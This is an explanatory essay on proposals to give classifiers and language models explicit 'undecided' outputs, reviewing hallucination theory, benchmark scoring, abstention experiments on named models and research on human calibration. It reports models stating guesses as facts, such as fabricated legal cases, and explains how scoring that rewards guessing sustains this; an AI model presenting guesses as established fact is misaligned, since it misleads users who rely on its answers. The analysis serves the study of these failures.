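# Deliberate "undecided" answers in automated decisions, and whether they work

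## The proposal to let machines answer "undecided"

An undecided state is an explicit output that designers build into a system for cases it should not decide, such as "don't know", "the evidence conflicts" or "pass this to a person". Some proposals call it an "indeterminacy state". The systems range from classifiers, which sort X-rays or loan applications into fixed categories, to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which answer in ordinary prose. In 2025 and 2026 several authors proposed giving such systems a few undecided states, arguing that the systems produce an answer even when they have little to base it on.

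Kreinovich, Kosheleva and colleagues (2026), in *All Modern AI Needs Is Intuitionistic Fuzzy*, illustrate the problem with a thought experiment in which there is one weak argument for a statement and none against it. They say a human expert would hesitate, and would most probably answer that there is too little information and that the matter needs further study, whereas an AI tool answers "yes". They give no data on how experts or tools behave in such a case.

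### How a machine arrives at "yes"

A yes-or-no classifier computes a raw score, or *logit*, for each of the two answers. The *softmax* function then turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The number for "yes" is exp(*x*₊) / (exp(*x*₊) + exp(*x*₋)), where *x*₊ and *x*₋ are the logits for "yes" and "no". Designers usually read each number as the system's *confidence* in that answer, its estimate of the probability that the answer is correct. The system outputs the answer with the larger number.

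If the logits are 0.2 for "yes" and 0 for "no", softmax gives 0.55 and 0.45, and the tool answers "yes", just as it would at 0.98. The problem in this weak-argument case is the output rule, which ignores the low confidence. Softmax also has a defect. It uses only the difference between the logits, so logits of 5.2 and 5 also give 0.55 and 0.45. If the logits stand for amounts of evidence, as Kreinovich and colleagues assume, the same confidence number can mean either almost no evidence or strong evidence on both sides, and these cases call for different responses.

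A language model uses the same function to generate text. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and turns the logits into probabilities. It then picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. These are probabilities of the next token, not of a claim being true. A model may divide its probability among "Yes", "They can" and "It is safe to", even though all three begin the same answer.

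Developers first *pretrain* a language model, adjusting the network until it predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text. They then show it sample answers, and later reinforce those of its own answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. Kreinovich and colleagues attribute the missing "don't know" to how training scores answers. If only correct answers count, and "yes" is slightly more likely than "no" on each of *N* questions, then answering "yes" every time earns a little over *N*/2 points, while "don't know" earns nothing. They add that the tools answer this way because the scoring favours it, not out of malice.

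The argument applies better to a classifier with two outputs than to a chatbot, which can already answer "I don't know". For a chatbot, the question is whether training makes it give that answer at the right times.

A system is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Unless a system is at least roughly calibrated, nobody can tell from a confidence of 55% how likely its answer is to be right.

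### Three versions of the proposal

Kreinovich and colleagues, who come from fuzzy logic, want a third answer for every yes-or-no question. Ideally, developers would judge answers in training by their *utility*, the value of each answer in the situation at hand, rather than by counting correct ones. Answering "don't know" wastes time and money on tests when a diagnosis is almost certain, but the tests are worth having when it is doubtful and both "yes" and "no" may be dangerous. Experts would have to rate the value of all three answers in each case, and Kreinovich and colleagues acknowledge that no such data exist. As a stopgap, they suggest a modified softmax that reserves a share of probability for "don't know". They estimate that about 5% of AI answers are wrong, which in emergency medicine would mean a wrong recommendation for one patient in 20, but they report no experiment on whether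 their change would lower that rate.

Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache (2026), in *The Third Answer*, address the person who reads the machine's output. Their book builds on neutrosophic logic, which Smarandache, a mathematician, introduced in 1995. It gives every claim three scores between 0 and 1, for truth (T), indeterminacy (I) and falsity (F), and lets the scores add up to more or less than 1. The user asks what supports the claim, what is unknown and what contradicts it, and the three rough scores lead to one of four zones:

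- Consensus: T is high, I and F are low. Act on the answer.
- Ambiguity: I is high. Look for more information.
- Contradiction: T and F are both high. Investigate both sides.
- Ignorance: all three are low, or I swamps the rest. Abstain.

The last chapter proposes an "honest machine" that would display the three scores with their sources, flag contradictions between sources, and decline to answer when I passes a limit, which would be stricter for medicine than for casual questions. Under the default cut-offs in the book's appendix, its main example, whether intermittent fasting is healthy, fits no zone. The book gives this question T = 0.65, I = 0.40 and F = 0.35 and places it between contradiction and ambiguity, but the cut-offs require F above 0.4 for contradiction and I above 0.5 for ambiguity.

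The book's evidence consists of worked scenarios, which are composites, and favourable comments from students and professionals. Its authors, Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache, also ran an experiment, reported in *Breaking the Chains of Probability* (2026), in which four OpenAI models scored five statements five times each. The three scores added up to more than 1 in 66 of the 100 ratings, including 19 of the 20 for a statement about lying to save a life. Mason (2026) repeated the exercise on models from five other companies and found sums above 1 in 84% of ratings. But the prompt stated that the scores need not add up to 1, and Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache accept that the result partly reflects that permission. The scores also did little to distinguish two quite different kinds of statement. "The number of stars in the universe is even" averaged 0.16, 0.87 and 0.28, while the paradox "This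 sentence is false" averaged 0.12, 0.87 and 0.37. Nobody made a decision with the scores, so the experiment cannot show that they improve decisions.

The third version, Ternary Moral Logic, by the developer Lev Goukassian, gives a system three states: proceed, pause and refuse. *The Code That Could Save Lives* bases the pause on moral complexity. A program scores a request on factors such as how many people it affects, whether the act is reversible and how much harm it could do. Above 0.7, the system pauses and may ask for human oversight. This differs from factual doubt, since a decision can affect many people and still be easy. *Preventing AI Hallucinations*, a later paper on the same framework, uses confidence instead. Low confidence blocks the output and calls a human operator, and if the operator does not reply in time, the system treats the silence as a rejection. The timeout therefore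 still produces a decision for a loan applicant or a patient waiting for treatment.

Of these authors, only Goukassian reports better decisions. On 1,000 moral scenarios, with 50 ethics researchers validating the results, harmful decisions fell from 28% to 9%, a drop of 68%. This is weak evidence because the article does not name the model, define harm or give the number of scenarios that ended in a pause. The number of pauses matters because a system that always pauses never does harm. *Ternary Moral Logic Framework*, an index of the project's files, instead gives 68% as the reduction in hallucinations (plausible falsehoods that a language model states as fact).

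### What sets an undecided state apart

Several familiar outputs resemble an undecided state, and a scenario in Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache's book helps to tell them apart. A doctor asks a decision-support system whether a 68-year-old patient who takes the painkiller naproxen and has a history of gastric ulcers can also take the antidepressant duloxetine. In the book, the system answers that the patient can take both drugs without changing the dose. The other outputs below are invented for comparison.

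| Output | What the doctor reads | What brings it about |
|---|---|---|
| Definite answer | "Yes. No change of dose." | The system's best guess |
| Hedge | "Generally yes, but every patient is different." | A habit of phrasing that fits any answer |
| Refusal | "I can't advise on medicines." | A rule about the topic, however certain the answer |
| Error message | "The request timed out." | A fault in the software or the connection |
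| Delay | "Yes. No change of dose", half a second later | A clock |
| Abstention | "Undecided: the evidence does not cover patients with this history." | Uncertainty about this case |
| Deferral | "Undecided: sent to the pharmacist, with the patient's history." | Uncertainty about this case, and a person who can take it |

Only abstention and deferral are undecided states. They depend on the system's uncertainty about the particular case, and they openly leave the decision unmade, so someone has to act next. A hedge adds a caveat but still answers "yes." If the same caveat follows every answer, the doctor learns nothing from it, so the prompts that Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache suggest forbid generic hedging. Refusal is the easiest to confuse with abstention, because the doctor gets no answer either way. But a system that refuses all questions about medicines also refuses those it would answer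 correctly.

Accounts of Goukassian's pause disagree about what it is. *Ternary Moral Logic*, the project's website, describes a pause that never halts execution and only records a hesitation, but a diagram on the same page shows the system holding back its output until it has logged the decision. *Triadic Logical Structures as Coordination Mechanisms in AI Architectures* describes a 500-millisecond pause that the hardware enforces. A person who takes longer over a hard question may be using the time to think, and an observer can infer doubt from the delay. A fixed half-second delay provides neither thought nor evidence of doubt unless the system uses the time to check something.

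### Five premises

Under their different logics the three versions share a chain of reasoning with five premises.

1. Machines overstate certainty and do not hesitate. These are two faults, and a machine can have one without the other. The classifier that answers "yes" at 0.55 does not overstate anything, but it answers all the same.
2. People hesitate in the right places, meaning that they hold back more often on the questions they would get wrong. The proposals support this with examples: the expert who wants further study, the physician who orders another test. Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache themselves supply a reason for doubt when they cite the psychologist Daniel Kahneman on how readily people build a confident story from incomplete information.
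3. A machine's uncertainty is measurable. Some quantity, available before anyone knows the right answer, has to be higher on the cases the machine gets wrong.
4. Designers can turn that quantity into a few usable states. This takes cut-off points, and if there is to be more than one undecided state, each needs to lead to a different action.
5. Acting on the states improves decisions.

The argument depends on some premises more than others. If people are bad at judging when to hesitate, the analogy with the human expert fails, but abstaining could still improve a machine's decisions. Deferral needs people who decide the difficult cases better than the machine does, even if they don't know when to abstain themselves. The premise about measurement matters more, because an undecided state with no link to error would appear at random. Even if every premise up to the design of the states holds,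 decisions may not improve, for instance because the person who receives a case has no time to look at it.

### What would count as working

A system that passes every case to a person makes no mistakes of its own, so a low error rate isn't enough to show that an undecided state works. It works if the total cost of using machine and people together, including the cost of the undecided cases, is lower than that of either full automation or full human review.

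Let *c* be the coverage, the share of cases that the machine answers itself, and *s* the selective error, its error rate on those cases. Let *r* be the reviewers' error rate on the rest, *h* the cost of one review (including any delay) and *L* the cost of one error. The average cost per case is then

*c* × *s* × *L* + (1 − *c*) × (*h* + *r* × *L*).

In an invented example, an error costs 100 and a review costs 2. The machine alone is wrong in 5% of cases, so full automation costs an average of 5 per case. People alone are wrong in 4%, so full review costs 2 + 4 = 6. If the machine decides only the 80% of cases on which it is most confident, it errs on 2% of those. Reviewers take the remaining 20% and err on 10% of them because these cases are hard. The average cost per case is then 1.6 for the machine's cases plus 2.4 for the reviewers', a total of 4, which is lower than for full automation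 or full review.

The gain depends on the machine sending the right cases to reviewers, and on the reviewers deciding those cases better than the machine would. If the machine picked its 20% at random, the cost would be 5.2, which is between the costs of full automation and full human review. No random split can cost less than the cheaper of those two. If the machine picked well but the reviewers got as many of the hard cases wrong as it would have (17%, on these figures), the cost would be 5.4, and full automation would again be cheaper.

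The cost of an error matters as much as the accuracy of the machine or the reviewers. With the same machine and reviewers, an undecided state that saves money when each error costs 100 loses money when each error costs 20, because full automation then costs 1 per case and the mixed arrangement costs 1.12.

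## Whether machines overstate certainty and lack hesitation

This premise combines two claims. The first is that machines state guesses as facts. Many current language models do this, though some now do so rarely. The second, in its strong form, is that nothing inside a model corresponds to doubt, so nothing could make it withhold an answer. This is wrong, at least for the models whose internals researchers have tested.

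### Where confident errors come from

Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache begin their book with Steven Schwartz, an American lawyer who asked ChatGPT for precedents and received six court cases that did not exist. When he asked whether they were real, ChatGPT said they were. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, and all three gave wrong answers. ChatGPT offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude an investment fund and DeepSeek "Perfect Guard Group Buy". ChatGPT first cautioned that the letters can mean different things in different contexts, but still guessed.

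Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining leads to errors even if the training text contains none. Their proof links writing a valid statement to recognising one.

Take a pile of statements. Half come from the same source as the training text and are all valid. The other half are plausible errors, drawn at random. Any language model can sort this pile, because it assigns a probability to every text: it labels a statement "valid" if the probability exceeds 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of plausible errors. Let *m* be the share of the pile that the model sorts wrongly, and *g* the share of errors in the text it generates. Then

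*g* ≥ 2*m* − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ.

Here |*V*| is the number of valid statements, which is often much smaller than the number of errors. For example, a question about someone's birthday has one right answer and 364 wrong ones. The term δ measures miscalibration as the difference between how often training text and generated text fall above the cut-off.

The factor of 2 comes from the make-up of the pile, in which each error accounts for 1/(2|*E*|) of the total. If the model mislabels an error as valid, it also generates that error with a probability above 1/|*E*|, more than twice its share of the pile. The model can also mislabel valid statements by giving them too low a probability. A calibrated model generates text below the cut-off about as often as such text occurs in training. Valid statements can make up at most |*V*|/|*E*| of what it generates there, so the rest must be errors. A model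 that sorts 10% of the pile wrongly will therefore make errors in at least about 20% of what it writes.

A model can learn spelling from examples, but birthdays follow no pattern, so nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's. Kalai and colleagues estimate how often models will get such facts wrong using Alan Turing's idea that the share of observations that have turned up exactly once approximates the chance that the next one will be new. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, then about 20% of further birthday questions will concern people whose birthday the model has never seen. A pretrained model should get at least about that many wrong. The exact bound is slightly lower, because it subtracts 2/364 (about half a percentage point), δ (the model's calibration error), and a term that shrinks as the training text grows. National capitals appear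 many times in the training text, and models rarely get them wrong.

Adding "I don't know" to the training text doesn't remove these errors. Suppose the text answers 90% of birthday questions with a date and the rest with "I don't know". A calibrated model reproduces roughly those proportions, even for people it has never come across, whose birthdays it has to guess more or less at random. Its probabilities are spread over the whole year, so they don't overstate its certainty, but stating a single date as fact does.

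The birthday result assumes that each question has one correct answer, that this answer can be written in only one way, and that the answers are random and independent of each other. It also assumes that the training questions come from the same distribution as the later ones and, above all, that the model is calibrated. Kalai and colleagues show that pretraining pushes a model toward calibration, because a model with a large calibration error δ could lower its training loss just by rescaling its probabilities. But later training can undo this calibration, and must do so for the model to stop hallucinating. For example, a model that answers every question with "I don't know" makes no errors. The theorem therefore explains where confident errors come from, but not why finished chatbots still make them.

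It doesn't cover every kind of error either. Models are notorious for inventing references, even though other texts usually mention a book or article many times. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks store such facts less reliably than a database would. They similarly suggest that language models miscount letters because they read tokens rather than letters.

### Why the guessing persists

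Kalai and colleagues give much the same explanation for guessing by finished chatbots as Kreinovich and colleagues give for classifiers. When a test gives credit only for right answers, guessing scores better on average than "I don't know", however unlikely the guess is to be right. Developers choose and tune their models using tests scored this way, which rewards guessing.

Kalai and colleagues checked whether ten influential benchmarks give credit for "I don't know". Eight came from two public rankings of language models, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard. The other two were SWE-bench, which tests programming, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from dozens of fields. Nine of the ten give practically no credit for "I don't know". The exception is WildBench, where language models grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Even there, an admission of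 ignorance may score only 3 or 4 because it doesn't help the user, while a fair answer with factual errors gets 5 or 6.

A model can rank above another on accuracy while giving more than three times as many wrong answers. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and left 2.6% unanswered. GPT-5-mini, a later OpenAI model, got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and left 63.2% unanswered.

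All this establishes the incentive, but it is less clear how much of the guessing the incentive causes, because the survey covers how tests score answers and not how companies train models. Three of the four authors work or have worked at OpenAI, so they have seen firsthand how much such scores count. But they report no experiment in which a model trained under different scoring guessed less. A company can also release a model that abstains often while the usual benchmarks still penalise abstaining, as OpenAI did with GPT-5-mini.

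A wrong answer on SimpleQA doesn't necessarily overstate certainty, because the benchmark sorts answers into right, wrong and unanswered, with no separate category for "I would guess". Humanity's Last Exam provides more direct evidence of overstatement. In mid-2025, when every reported score on it was below 30%, most models had calibration errors above 70%. Kalai and colleagues also tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on questions that stated a penalty for errors. When the penalty for an error was three times the reward for a right answer, all four would have scored higher by never answering.

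### Rates in current models

Newer figures come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a benchmark of factual recall in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so unanswered questions neither raise nor lower it. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model does not answer correctly, not among all questions.

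The table compares three versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable with Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The figures for Fable 5 and 5.1 come from Artificial Analysis (2026) and an earlier version of the benchmark, which contained more easy questions. The shares of wrong and unanswered questions are calculated from the published scores. The limits for Gemini 4 Argon are calculated from its hallucination rate and the third-place score of 64, which its net score can't exceed.

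| Model | Benchmark version | Right | Wrong | Unanswered or partly answered | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 65% | 22% | 13% | 64% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1.1 | 79% | 12% | 9% | about 57% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1.1 | at most about 66% | 1% to 4% | about a third or more | 4% |

Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy and net score on the benchmark, but when it doesn't get a question right, it gives a wrong answer more than half the time instead of abstaining. It answers about 91% of the questions (its coverage) and gets about 13% of those wrong (its selective error). Gemini 4 Argon answers fewer questions and may have less knowledge, but it almost always abstains when it lacks the right answer. The net score treats one wrong answer as cancelling one right answer, so Gemini may be the better choice for someone who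 loses a lot from a wrong answer.

Models have improved quickly over the past year. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark in November 2025, even the best models gave barely more right answers than wrong ones. Fable 5.2 gives between six and seven right answers for every wrong one, on a harder set of questions.

Several newer Claude models, though, give more right answers than their predecessors but are no better at withholding wrong ones. Fable 5.1 got about two percentage points more right than Fable 5 and about two points more wrong, so its net score stayed level. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Opus 5 is more likely than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, to answer when it is uncertain. Its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%, although its net score improved by 7. Anthropic reports the same pattern for Claude Mythos 5.1,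 which abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions and gives both more right and more wrong answers. Fable 5.2 has a lower hallucination rate than Fable 5.1, but on different questions.

The differences between models are evidence against any general claim that machines present guesses as facts. A model doesn't need to be large to hold back from guessing. LFM3-1.7B, which is tiny by current standards, has the third-lowest hallucination rate on the benchmark, at 8%. How a developer trains a model seems to matter more than its size. All these rates measure recall, so we can infer little from them about a chatbot that can look up the answer.

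### Signals that make a model hold back

A model might produce "I don't know" as a stock reply to certain kinds of question, without any internal signal of doubt. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested this in a four-phase experiment, reported in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions with one right and three wrong options. Most of the analysis concerns GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, but they also tested Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B.

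In Phase 1, GPT-4o had to choose one of the four options, and it got 63.7% right. The researchers measured its confidence as the probability it gave to the chosen option. GPT-4o overstated its certainty in these raw probabilities too, by a wide margin. To bring them into line with its accuracy, the researchers had to divide the logits by 4.1, which turns 98% in a two-way choice into 72%. The probabilities still helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, the right one had the higher confidence about 90% of the time.

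In Phase 2, the same questions came with a fifth option, which was not to answer. The researchers urged caution in the prompt and warned that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them had one. GPT-4o now got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong, and abstained on 56.6%. Its confidence in Phase 1, before it had the fifth option, predicted which questions it would skip. Confidence had about ten times the effect of any other explanation the researchers tested, such as the question's difficulty, topic or wording, or how much relevant material a Wikipedia search turned up. GPT-4o was as likely to answer as to abstain when its confidence was about 77%. The shift was gradual, and ten extra points of confidence lowered the chance of abstention by about 12 points.

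GPT-4o abstained, but not very selectively. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%. Compared with Phase 1, it avoided errors on 22.9% of all questions but gave up right answers on 33.7%. If its other answers were the same as in Phase 1, it would have got about 60% of the skipped questions right. Abstaining whenever its Phase 1 confidence fell below a strict cut-off should have worked much better.

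Low confidence might predict abstention without causing it, because something else might drive both. To test for causation, Kumaran and colleagues altered the confidence signal in Phase 3. This requires access to a model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, so they used Gemma 3 27B, which anyone can download. They averaged the activations for 25 questions that Gemma had answered correctly with high confidence, did the same for 25 it had answered correctly with low confidence, and took the difference between the two averages. Then, while Gemma worked on 500 other questions, they added a small multiple of this difference to its activations or subtracted it. Gemma normally abstained on 28.2% of the questions. It abstained on 66.5% when they shifted its activations furthest towards low confidence, and on 7.0% when they shifted them furthest towards high confidence.

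This is strong evidence that abstention has an internal cause that researchers can manipulate, but weaker evidence that the cause is confidence in the answer. The researchers selected high- and low-confidence questions by ranking them on the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of the abstention option. The difference they extracted may therefore partly be a tendency to choose the abstention option, in which case strengthening it would be expected to make Gemma abstain more. Their statistical analysis attributes 67% of the effect to shifts in confidence and 26% to a changed decision rule, but its measure of confidence also includes the probability of abstaining.

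Gemma's accuracy on the questions it answered also barely depended on how often it declined to answer, at 59.2% when it answered a third of the questions and 53.7% when it answered 93%. Something in Gemma worked like hesitation, but it was a poor guide to which questions Gemma should leave unanswered. Gemma's confidence separated right from wrong answers only a little better than chance, scoring 62% on the measure where GPT-4o reached 90%.

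Phase 4 tested whether models can follow a threshold by instructing them to answer only if their confidence exceeded a given figure, from 0 to 100% in steps of ten. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, and its Phase 1 confidence still predicted which questions it would skip. But in this test it was overcautious rather than overconfident. At a confidence of 80%, it abstained half the time even when the threshold was only about 46%.

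After Phase 1, the researchers showed each model its own answer and asked how likely it was to be correct. This stated confidence was worse than the model's probabilities at telling right answers from wrong ones, but it helped to predict abstention in all four models beyond what the probabilities predicted. The researchers could also estimate both kinds of confidence from Gemma's activations just before it answered. Gemma apparently has an internal state that neither its probabilities nor its stated confidence fully captures.

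How readily this state affects behaviour varies widely. The researchers left a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions in Phase 2. With the first version of the Phase 4 prompt, Gemma abstained on under 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The wording made a large difference. Of the 20 paraphrases the researchers then tried, 13 brought abstention above 80% at the highest threshold. The experiment covers only multiple-choice questions and models that answered without reasoning first.

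Anthropic's researchers found a different mechanism in a Claude model in 2025. In their account, a "can't answer" circuit is active by default, and a familiar name in the question switches it off. A default of not answering is the reverse of the usual picture of a machine that always answers. The mechanism would also produce confident errors, because the model can recognise a name without knowing the fact in question. For example, it could recognise a famous scientist's name, which would switch off the circuit, and then guess the title of one of the scientist's early papers.

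### Whose uncertainty it is

These findings don't necessarily show that the model itself is uncertain, since a filing cabinet can also hold contradictory reports. In *Can machines be uncertain?*, Rosa (2026) distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty is a property of the system's information, which leaves a question open, while subjective uncertainty is the system's own attitude. People can have one without the other. A person can be certain that there are intelligent aliens on some distant planet although the evidence leaves the matter open, or doubt that they can learn Italian despite conclusive evidence that they can.

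Rosa, a philosopher, sets consciousness aside and argues that a state counts as a system's uncertainty only if it has the effects that uncertainty has, such as making the system hesitate over decisions that depend on the open question. But if a network is 85% confident in a claim and the larger program containing it treats everything above 80% as true, the program asserts the claim flatly and draws further conclusions from it.

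Rosa prefers to say that a program that acts as if it were certain has no uncertainty of its own, even if one of its parts is unsure. It may seem more natural to say that the program is uncertain and ignores its uncertainty, but Rosa objects that this gives no rule for when a whole system inherits the uncertainty of its parts. For example, a program might consult two networks, one unsure and one sure, and follow the sure one. The program as a whole then doesn't seem unsure. Rosa acknowledges that, on this view, nobody can criticise the program for disregarding its own uncertainty.

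If Rosa is right, the classifier that answers "yes" at 0.55 is not uncertain, and adding an undecided state helps create doubt rather than just report it, because the low score can then change the answer. Rosa makes a similar point about a network that classifies animals. If its only outputs are 1 for "mammal" and 0 for "not a mammal", it can't be undecided about a bear, but it can if the design also allows 0.5.

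Kumaran and colleagues' experiment raises a difficulty for this view. In Phase 1, GPT-4o had to answer every question. In Phase 2, it had a fifth option, to leave the question unanswered, and it tended to choose this when its Phase 1 confidence had been low. If only a state that actually causes hesitation counts as uncertainty, then GPT-4o became uncertain only when it got the fifth option. That seems wrong, because a student in an exam that forbids blanks is no less unsure for having to tick a box. Rosa could reply that the state only has to be able to cause hesitation, since the theory already allows for "implicit" uncertainty that has not yet had an effect. GPT-4o's low confidence would then be a good candidate for uncertainty of its own.

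A signal that tracks the machine's errors is useful to the designer of an undecided state, whether or not the signal counts as an attitude.

### Longer reasoning

A delay counts as hesitation only if uncertainty about the question causes it. Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which can look like hesitation, and users can often choose how much effort a model puts in. A model that takes longer because the user has raised the effort setting is closer to Goukassian's fixed half-second pause. Checking a step or going back on one is a better candidate for hesitation if low confidence triggers it, but Kumaran and colleagues regard whether it does as an open question.

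The evidence on whether reasoning reduces overconfidence is mixed. Kumaran and colleagues cite Yoon and colleagues' finding that even models without special training in reasoning become better calibrated when a prompt asks them to think step by step. They also cite *AbstentionBench* (2025), in which Kirichenko and colleagues report that reasoning models fail on unanswerable questions. The two findings are compatible because a model can correctly estimate its chance of being right at 40% and then answer anyway.

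Results for the newest models suggest that reasoning mainly helps them find more answers rather than judge when to abstain. When Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5.2 at several effort settings, accuracy rose from 77% to 79% and the net score from 64 to 67 between the third-highest setting and the highest. The share of wrong answers therefore fell by about one point, from 13% to 12%, and the hallucination rate stayed at roughly 57%. In Kalai and colleagues' test, the four models that would have done better by never answering were all reasoning models.

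### Is "I don't know" structurally impossible?

Language models can decline to answer. GPT-5-mini left 63% of SimpleQA questions unanswered, and Gemini 4 Argon declines nearly every question it can't answer correctly. These results contradict, if taken literally, Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache's claim in a 2026 book that the architecture of language models makes the sentence "I don't know" "structurally impossible". GPT-5-mini was already in use when the book was published.

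The book also claims that a model has no switch between a reliable mode and a guessing mode, and no internal variable for "I don't know", because training rewards predicting the next word rather than truth, so the same mechanism produces true and false statements. This is a fair description of pretraining, and it fits Kalai and colleagues' theorem. But it doesn't follow that the model has no information about how well supported an answer is. GPT-4o's probabilities carried such information, and researchers could make Gemma abstain more or less by changing its activations. The "can't answer" circuit in Claude comes close to being the missing switch, though a familiar name is enough to flip it. The argument also overlooks training after pretraining, when developers can reward a model for abstaining.

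Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache also say it is possible to build AI systems that express uncertainty. They may mean a new architecture, but some ordinary language models already abstain.

The weaker claim still holds that models often have some internal indication that an answer is doubtful but don't show it to the reader. Schwartz, for example, got invented cases in the same assured tone as real ones. The proposal for undecided states depends on this weaker claim, because if models had no internal indication of doubt, a designer would have to find the uncertainty somewhere outside the model.

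## How well people hesitate

The proposals for undecided states are modeled on careful experts, such as a doctor who orders another test. How well real people match this model depends on the task. Weather forecasters' stated doubts match their errors closely and doctors' only loosely, while on one set of trivia questions people's doubts were unrelated to their errors.

### Confidence that moves too little

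When people say they are 90% sure of their answers to moderately difficult general-knowledge questions, they are typically right only about 75% of the time. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), in *Calibration of Probabilities*, reviewed the early experiments and found overconfidence in most tasks. Overconfidence is worse when people estimate quantities. When they give a range they are 98% sure contains the true value, the value falls outside it 20% to 50% of the time instead of 2%.

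People can also be underconfident. Lichtenstein and colleagues describe a 1962 experiment in which Oskamp showed students, trainees and experienced clinical psychologists the personality-test profiles of 200 hospital patients. The participants judged whether each man was there for psychiatric or purely medical reasons, and estimated how likely they were to be right. The students got 70% right with an average confidence of 78%. On the easy profiles, though, all three groups were slightly underconfident, getting 87% right with a confidence of 83%.

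Psychologists call this the *hard-easy effect*. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) explains that the effect appears whenever confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does, so people don't have to be vain to show it. This is a problem for anyone who wants to copy human hesitation, because a person who answers whenever they feel 80% sure will answer too many hard questions and skip some easy ones they would have got right.

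Doctors can remain confident even when they are usually wrong. In an experiment with 118 American physicians, accuracy fell from 55.3% on easier cases to 5.8% on harder ones, but average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 out of ten. More confident physicians also asked for fewer additional tests, so misplaced confidence can affect a patient's care.

Hesitation is about what people do, so it differs slightly from stated confidence. *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy* reports an experiment that comes closer to measuring it. Medical residents wanted to look something up in 59% of the cases they diagnosed correctly and 68% of those they got wrong, a difference that could be due to chance. If they had left every case where they wanted to look something up undecided, they would have kept 41% of their correct diagnoses and 32% of their wrong ones. Their accuracy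 on the remaining cases would have been only about six percentage points higher than on all cases. GPT-4o gained about five points in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment when it could leave questions unanswered.

The comparison is rough, since a sensible doctor may want to check a diagnosis that is probably right. The residents did have some sense of which cases were hard. They rated the cases they got wrong as more complex and put more effort into them, but they wanted help with them barely more than with the others.

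High confidence is some evidence that a judgment is correct. In *Impact of Diagnostic Confidence, Perceived Difficulty, and Clinical Experience*, clinicians looking for melanoma on the face were right in 76% to 80% of the cases where they felt highly confident, regardless of experience. They were still wrong in at least one in five of these cases, where they would be least likely to hesitate.

### What feedback explains

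Weather forecasters do much better. In 1906 Ernest Cooke, the government astronomer of Western Australia, published the results of 1,951 predictions he had graded by certainty. Of the predictions he marked "almost certain", 98.5% came true, as did 93.8% of those with "normal probability" and 78.7% of the "doubtful" ones. By the late 1960s American forecasters were giving percentages. Lichtenstein and colleagues report that over one year, the forecast chance of rain for the period immediately ahead differed from how often it rained by an average of only 3 percentage points.

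Later figures are somewhat worse. Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, checked 1.4 million rain forecasts by the US National Weather Service. It rained 2 to 6 percentage points more often than forecast, depending on the season and how far ahead the forecasts were made. Most of the stated percentages failed a strict test of calibration, but with so many forecasts, even small deviations fail such a test. The service rarely displayed a 10% chance of rain, and Bickel and colleagues counted a missing figure as zero, which may partly explain why the forecast chances were too low.

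The forecasters probably succeed because they find out the next day whether they were right, while a doctor may never learn what became of a patient. Small experiments support this. In 1958 Adams and Adams had 14 people judge whether pairs of words were synonyms, antonyms or unrelated, and showed them their calibration after each session. By the fifth session 13 of them had improved, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy had shrunk by 48%. Among six people who saw only a tally of their answers, without scores, the gap grew by 36%.

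Feedback can improve calibration without showing people which answers to doubt. Oskamp trained some of the students in calibration, and their average confidence fell from 78% to 74% while their accuracy stayed at 68%. A general drop in confidence brings the average closer to actual accuracy, but choosing which cases to leave undecided requires *discrimination*, which means being more confident in right answers than in wrong ones.

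*Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration* reports a randomised trial with 125 medical interns. The results suggest that feedback helps least on difficult cases, where hesitation would be most useful. The researchers measured how closely the interns' average confidence followed their average accuracy, on a scale from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect one). The figure was 0.05 without feedback, and 0.12 and 0.19 with two different kinds of feedback. On difficult cases it was 0.01 or 0.02 in every group.

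Training, like feedback, can help. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, analysed 494,552 forecasts of world events by 2,860 volunteers over three years. The volunteers' confidence exceeded their accuracy by only 3 percentage points, and by 1 point among those who had training and worked in teams. An hour of training halved overconfidence over the following year. It taught volunteers, among other things, to start from how often similar events had happened and to average several opinions.

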